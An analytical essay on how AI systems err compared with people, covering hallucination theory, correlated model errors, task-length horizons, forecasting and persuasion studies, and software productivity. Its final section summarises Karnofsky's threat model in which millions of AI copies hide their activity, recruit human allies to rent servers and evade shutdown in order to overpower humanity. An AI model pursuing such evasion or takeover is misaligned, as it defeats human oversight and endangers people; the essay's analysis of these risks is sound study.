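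Even if humanity as a whole is credited with a machine's abilities, a new record set by the machine is evidence that it can outdo everyone together, at least on that problem, because people had the same libraries and nobody had found the answer. How strong the evidence is depends on how hard they had looked. Isaac Newton is said to have argued with a colleague about kissing numbers in 1694, and mathematicians have worked on them ever since. Many other problems are still open because only a few people have tried them, and only briefly.

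## How machines err, compared with people

In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." This concluded an argument about what a machine should do when it has no sure way of finding the answer. The sentence sounds like a paradox when it is reprinted by itself, as it is in *Alan M. Turing Quotes* from Today in Science History.

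Logicians have shown that for certain formal systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. Suppose a machine tries by checking all possible proofs in order of length. If a formula has a proof, the machine will eventually find it. But if it has found none after a year, either the formula is unprovable or its shortest proof is longer than any the machine has checked. The machine can keep searching, perhaps for ever, or it can guess. Any machine for this job must sometimes fail to answer or sometimes be wrong, because one that always answered correctly would contradict the logicians' result.

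A mathematician seems to be better off than a machine, because he would look for new methods of proof until he could decide. Turing replied that mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods. He said we easily overlook these blunders and give the man another chance, but a machine "would probably be allowed no mercy." He asked for fair play for the machine. The theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, and they don't show how intelligent a machine might be if it were not expected to be infallible.

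The argument applies to anyone who has to answer without a sure method. A doctor must often treat a patient before the test results arrive, and a forecaster must give a probability when the information doesn't determine the outcome. Both will sometimes be wrong unless they refuse to answer, so a mistake on a hard question is poor evidence of low ability.

Mistakes are not evidence of intelligence. O'Reilly's *Artificial intelligence?* argues that a machine must make mistakes to imitate human intelligence, and cites Turing's 1950 paper, in which an imaginary computer gets a sum wrong. That computer errs to pass for a person, and would be better at arithmetic if it stopped. The theorem-sorting machine of 1947, by contrast, could not avoid mistakes without also losing some of its right answers.

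### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should be expected to state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof connects generating statements to the seemingly easier task of classifying them as true or false.

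In one possible test of a language model, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model gives every statement a probability, and it counts as accepting a statement if that probability is more than one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. If there are a million possible falsehoods and the model accepts 200,000 of them, each has a probability of more than one in a million, so together they have more than 20 percent. The model will therefore state a falsehood more than 20 percent of the time, but these errors affect only 10 percent of the test, because falsehoods make up half of it.

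The general result also allows for true statements that the model wrongly rejects:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here *V* is the number of true statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are usually small, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one, and ordinary imitation training pushes δ towards zero.

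A model can learn to reject spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a base model's rate of false statements is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, apart from small corrections. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

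The number of facts that appear only once in a text indicates how many facts are missing from it. The idea is Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 20 percent. Similarly, a text with many birthdays that appear only once has probably left out many others.

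None of this rules out a model stating a truth that its training text left out. An earlier version of the theory could suggest otherwise, because it counted a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the source of the training documents. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors.

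Not every model has to state falsehoods. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never be wrong, though few people would find it useful. Even a superhuman machine would be unable to answer some questions. If someone asked it to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, the best it could do would be to reply "I don't know".

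### When guessing pays

Developers could train a model to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know."

Suppose a model can make a guess that has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing earns

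0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

points on average, and "I don't know" is the better choice.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher on a test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. The guessing model wins by 72 points to 60 if there is no penalty, but loses by 60 to 44 if each mistake deducts a point.

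Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is more than 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, for example, a mistake costs nine points.

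The explanation of why models bluff is plausible, but the survey of benchmarks shows only what the tests reward. To find out how much of the bluffing comes from the tests, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them.

### Errors we share with machines and errors we don't

Students bluff in exams for the same reason, which is why some national exams take off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues think models always act as if they are taking an exam, whereas people learn to admit uncertainty in everyday life, where inventing a friend's birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

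Language models also repeat particular errors from their training text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened. A chess model similarly repeats a blunder that most of the players it learned from make. Later training partly corrects this in language models by making them less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A bias of judgement differs from a false belief because it can distort answers on any subject. Overconfidence is one such bias, and researchers can measure it in the same way in people and machines. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce the results. The base model, which had been trained to imitate human text, was well calibrated, but it became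 less so after reinforcement learning. So any overconfidence GPT-4 had in that test did not come simply from copying overconfident people. The test covered one older model and one kind of question, but it is a reason not to assume that every human-looking fault in a machine comes from us.

Other errors are unlike ours. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Any child who can spell the word would say one, but the model answered two or three each time, and other leading chatbots gave answers as high as six and seven. The likely cause is that language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter, so counting the Ds depends on first working out how each chunk is spelled. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted reliably.

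DeepSeek-V3's mistake reflects the form in which it receives text more than its ability to reason, but a user who trusted it to count letters would still have got the wrong number.

A person and a model may give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a person may say lead because lead is a heavy material. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may get it wrong because the question is unlike most of those in their training text. Matching wrong answers therefore isn't enough to show that a model has inherited a human bias. It would help to change the wording in ways that should affect only people or only the model, and see whether both still make the same errors.

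### Models that make the same mistakes as each other

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would explain. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined how 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23 percent would have picked the most common wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 percent.

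*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in much larger collections of models, including one of 349. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often when they erred. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

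Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked as making the same mistake. This could also help explain why more accurate models agree more. It is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If the models had erred independently and each had been right only 80 percent of the time, a majority would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent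 of the questions, but someone who didn't already know the law could not have told which model to believe.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model, also wrong 10 percent of the time, checks it by answering the same questions. If the two err independently, the checker will miss at most about 10 of the 100 mistakes. If it shares 80 percent of the first model's mistakes, it will approve 80 of them. A more accurate checker should make fewer mistakes, but if *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is right, a larger share of them will be mistakes the first model also makes.

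Human experts share mistakes too, because they read the same textbooks. The machine errors that seem strangest, such as miscounting letters, are easy for a person to catch. A person and a machine that fail on different questions may therefore check each other better than two similar machines or two people from the same school.

### How reliable models are on longer tasks

Much useful work takes many steps, rather than the single answer a test question needs, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a machine gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has an 80 percent chance of completing 22 steps and a 50 percent chance of completing 69. Halving its error rate would about double the number of steps in both cases. If it could also notice and repair its mistakes, it could complete even longer tasks.

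METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
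4. The task length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it passes 80 percent.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The length of the tasks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete depended heavily on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, so the tasks were about five and a half times shorter at the higher rate.

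The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. The two figures for GPT-5 imply that *b* is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed 95 percent of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of half a minute. These are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

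On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task. Running GPT-5 again would help only on the tasks with mixed results. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, but the horizon doesn't show which ones they are.

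### How far to trust the horizons

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In 2026 the best models began to exceed what the test could measure reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

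The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would take, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as a regular employee would. But it averages only successful attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than any one model's horizon.

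*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than those that take two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. This makes 80 percent horizons between two and 30 minutes, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes, especially hard to estimate precisely.

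In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and that nobody has shown how models do at 95 or 99 percent. METR's reply to this kind of objection is that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels to do the same. Both points can be true. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of a little over two hours at 80 percent, which is much longer than GPT-5's 25 minutes but still well short of a working day.

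Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that people can read too much into even the 80 percent figures, and quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few tasks involve mistakes that are hard to undo. In an office, a single wrong email to a client may be hard to take back.

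OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of real research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap between benchmarks and practice is real, but the figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

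*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from only two kinds of task, and people had to decide what counted as good. But they fit the pattern in games and research, where machines have done best when a verifier could check whether they were right.

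### Strange mistakes and better averages

A machine can make mistakes that no person would make and still do better on average than every person. Suppose the best radiologist in the world misreads 50 scans in 1,000, all of them difficult. A machine misreads 20, of which 15 are difficult and 5 are so easy that a student would get them right. The machine makes less than half as many mistakes as the radiologist, but someone who saw only the five easy scans it misread would think it incompetent.

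The comparison changes if the odd mistakes do more harm. If each of the five easy scans involves an emergency, and missing one is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, the machine's mistakes do 15 + 5 × 10 = 65 units of harm, against 50 for the radiologist's. Counting errors is therefore not enough to choose between them. A hospital would also want to know what happens after each kind of mistake, and whether a person would notice it in time.

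In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur Go player, won nearly all his games against one of the strongest Go programs by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a threat a human player would have noticed. The program could still beat any professional who played normally. Its weakness had hardly mattered while opponents did not know about it, but Pelrine could steer every game towards the kind of position in which the program failed.

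## What greater intelligence achieves in forecasting, persuasion and production

A better Go program could have avoided Pelrine's trap, because everything it needed to know was on the board. But neither a person nor a cleverer machine can work out from a fair coin's earlier tosses how it will land next. Error is *irreducible* when the available information does not settle the answer, so no solver can eliminate it. If most of the questions we care about are like the coin toss, a machine could be far more intelligent than its makers and still achieve little more than they do.

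Forecasting shows how small the remaining room can be. Researchers often mark forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent, and scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. On average she can expect

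0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Someone who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*,

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. In this example it accounts for 0.01 of the worse forecaster's 0.22, and perfect judgement could not reduce the other 0.21.

Such a small lead is hard to detect. The two forecasters would have to answer more than 300 questions like this one before the expected difference between them reached ordinary statistical significance. But the lead could still be worth money. If a prediction market sold a 60-cent ticket that paid a dollar if the event happened, the perfect forecaster could expect to make 10 cents on each ticket, a return of 17 percent.

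The floor of 0.21 can also fall, because the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a hundred events each seem to have a 70 percent chance, and a forecaster finds a clue that separates them into fifty with a 90 percent chance and fifty with a 50 percent chance. The forecaster's expected score is then (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, which beats the "perfect" forecaster's 0.21. The best score anyone has achieved may therefore reflect the limit of what anyone could know, or only of what people have noticed so far.

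### The claim that people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people already perform close to the limit in several areas where others expect machines to far surpass them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them change the planet's climate. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people aided by AI.

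Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outplay people at chess, and attribute this to speed. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess. In many others, they think, irreducible error is high and people are already near the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience.

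*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. The objection is fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that someone working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, so their combined score reveals little about the person. A more informative test is whether the person and program together still do better than the program alone.

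The reply also cites the prediction of protein shapes, where the limit people had reached turned out to be only a human one, and questions whether we can tell from our position how random the world is. The example shows that experts can be far from the best possible accuracy without knowing it. But a protein already has a shape when someone tries to predict it, whereas the result of next year's election may depend on things that have not happened yet.

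### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can certainly be better than the average person's. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. It is harder to say whether forecasts could be much better than the superforecasters'.

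The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In an earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute found that the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year's progress for language models, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

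The institute announced in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. These questions often concern one-off events, so looking up how often something happened in the past is of limited help.

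Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports overall ForecastBench scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model, which placed fourth. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which predicting every outcome correctly with certainty earns 100 and always saying 50 percent earns 50. If every event had a 70 percent chance, the best possible forecaster would get only 54. Nobody knows how predictable the questions were, so a score of 69 does not show how much room is left for improvement.

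Cassi's system is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but the test's *p*-value of 0.41 is consistent with a small lead for either side as well as with a tie. The human data are also limited. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and according to *The copier line*, half of their overall score depends on just 57 resolved market questions.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because people and machines have answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at roughly 0.039 in April 2026, against 0.059 for the best AI. By August, *The copier line* put the superforecasters' adjusted score at about 0.060, although they had made no new forecasts in between. More of their old questions may have resolved, or the adjustment may have changed,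 but the shift is about as large as April's gap between the superforecasters and the best AI.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. *Not So Fast* argues that the test compares machines that keep improving with how people performed in 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that machines have better access to data on weather, sport and finance, and that if enough systems take the test often enough, one will eventually win by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation now that systems from several companies have reached about the same level.

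Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores, where 0 means a draw and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last result is too close to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat all 274 bots.

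On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The victory is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives the most points to entrants whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at all hours.

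*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that machines have caught up with human forecasters because they do research faster. The forecaster used to think that machines lacked the judgement people get from living. He now thinks that forecasters often use judgement because they have no time for the research that would replace it. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

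Two close seasons are too few to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so *AI is not normal technology* is premature in claiming that events are already falsifying it. A draw would be expected if both were near the lowest possible forecasting error, but also if improving bots were just now overtaking people. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several years while language models improve at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

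Machine forecasts that are only as accurate as people's can still change what people are able to do, because they are faster and cheaper. A prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A town council that could never afford superforecasters could get a forecast for every item on its agenda. If power matters more than intelligence, the lower price may matter more than a few points on the index.

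### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked paid volunteers to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchange typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a machine about something unrelated to politics.

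The human persuaders included ordinary people, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with the control group, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

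| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

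The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the volunteers mostly couldn't tell them apart.

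In this experiment, the AI's advantage seems to come more from speed than from greater wisdom. That is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness hardly matters in most tasks. But the experiment may exaggerate how much slowness matters, because the researchers stopped everyone from pasting in text. A canvasser who could paste from a good file of prepared answers might have closed part of the gap.

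In a further experiment with real money, volunteers talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the volunteers again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Volunteers who had discussed the charity received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. These results are for a single conversation, and the study did not test the effect of many.

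The results contradict the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in typed conversations between strangers. They do not refute the narrower prediction about making people act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that a test in which people give up a small bonus to charity is not good evidence, since people often give to charity anyway. Losing a few pence to Save the Children is also very different from giving one's savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would approve a proper test of whether people could be persuaded to do that.

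### What slows a clever machine down

Persuasion requires only somebody to talk to, but most work requires more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks what limits the returns to intelligence. Economists ask a similar question about workers. On a farm with plenty of workers and hardly any land, another worker will add little to the harvest.

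Amodei gives several reasons why more intelligence might add little. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time, and a scientist often has to see one result before planning the next experiment. Sometimes the data do not exist. Particle physicists, for example, cannot work out by thought alone what a larger accelerator would find. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors ruin long-range predictions. Laws, safety trials and people's habits slow progress, and even a more intelligent system cannot break the laws of physics.

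How much these obstacles matter depends on what the intelligence is used for. A drug project with ten rounds of experiments, each needing one week of planning and four in the laboratory, would take 50 weeks. A machine that planned instantly but chose the same experiments would cut this only to 40 weeks. If it also chose better experiments and needed only four rounds, it would finish in 16 weeks, even though each round still took four weeks in the laboratory.

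Amodei expects intelligence to get round more of these obstacles over time, but never all of them. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the machine, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that many of these limits *should* lie outside it. Both sides can be right about different obstacles. Choosing better experiments saves laboratory time, but it does not shorten a trial if the regulator wants patients followed for five years.

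### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for these limits, because language models write code well and developers leave records of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier.

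The first coding tools, which suggested the next few words of code, raised the number of commits (recorded batches of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. Yet the developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. The number of lines of code rose to about 17 times the original, but that doesn't measure the software's value to the people who buy it.

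Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. Suppose the supply of code becomes *A* times as large while the human effort stays the same. With the degree of substitution they estimate, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

1 / ∛(θ/*A*³ + 1 − θ),

where θ measures how much that stage depends on its supply of code. If θ is one half, doubling the supply raises the stage's output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent, because somebody still has to read the code.

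The gap between 180 and 30 percent is somewhat exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. The fairer comparison leaves them out, and is between 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The tools were not assigned at random, so the developers who adopted them may have had busier months ahead anyway, though the researchers matched them with people who had been equally active.

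There is little sign that people used the extra software. The number of new applications rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, sharply in two, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. A larger share of new applications failed to attract even a modest number of users. This may be because the new programs are poor or because people need time to find them, but the data cannot show which.

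Delays from human review can be reduced, unlike irreducible error such as the randomness in a coin toss. A company can hire more reviewers, and a better machine might write code that needs less checking. The 30 percent figure therefore describes how people worked with these tools between 2022 and 2026, and a cleverer machine could add more.

### Where there is room above people, and where nobody knows

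The evidence that machines can do much better than the best people is strongest where the solver already has the information that determines the answer, as in Go and some open mathematical problems. For now, the evidence is also strong for persuasion by text, though the machine's lead there may be mostly in speed. Forecasts of public events a few months ahead so far show little or no room to improve on the best people. The developers who wrote much more code had not been held back by a shortage of code.

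Forecasters disagree about how AI compares with people over longer periods. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, who thinks people still have an edge on questions that take years to resolve. Good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for politics, and finding it may require a much better forecaster than any we have.

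Decisions depend more on what would happen if we acted differently than on plain forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and the institute is still working on a better test. These questions are also hard to score, because the Democrats will either win or lose and nobody will see what the market would have done otherwise.

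## Whether human-like error limits the danger

If machines forecast no better than the best people and also make mistakes, they may seem no more dangerous than people. Their errors would be like ours, and we have lived with human error for a long time.

The argument has some force, because a harmful plan usually has many steps and any of them can expose it. Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody. The fraudster has a 36 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and with 50 steps the chance falls to 8 percent. Societies also don't rely on everybody being honest or careful. Banks require two signatures on large payments, auditors check the accounts, and police investigate suspected crimes. These checks work fairly well against people who are as clever as those who designed them.

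Even if human-like error made a machine no more dangerous than people, that would not be very comforting. People started two world wars, and the armies that fought them made mistakes every day. The worst things people have done took large, organised groups, so it may be wrong to compare one machine with one person.

### An army of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the comparison with groups in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He imagined systems that could do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer, rather than machines vastly cleverer than people. He asked only whether these systems could win if they turned on us, and left for later the question of why they might.

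His argument relies on the fact that a system takes far more computing to train than to run. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

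These figures come from a forecast for about 2036 and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a tenth as many copies would still be 30 million, more than a hundred times the staff of Google.

Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could find human allies to rent other servers for them, or hide what they were doing. He thinks the AI systems of rival companies and governments would not help if the systems sided with each other against us. He expects some warning signs, but points out that rebels often stay quiet until they see a chance of winning, and then move quickly.

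The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is his assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Three hundred million AI workers who wanted different things would not act as a single force. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily because they are alike, but they would also share errors, so a weakness that people found in one copy would probably exist in all of them.

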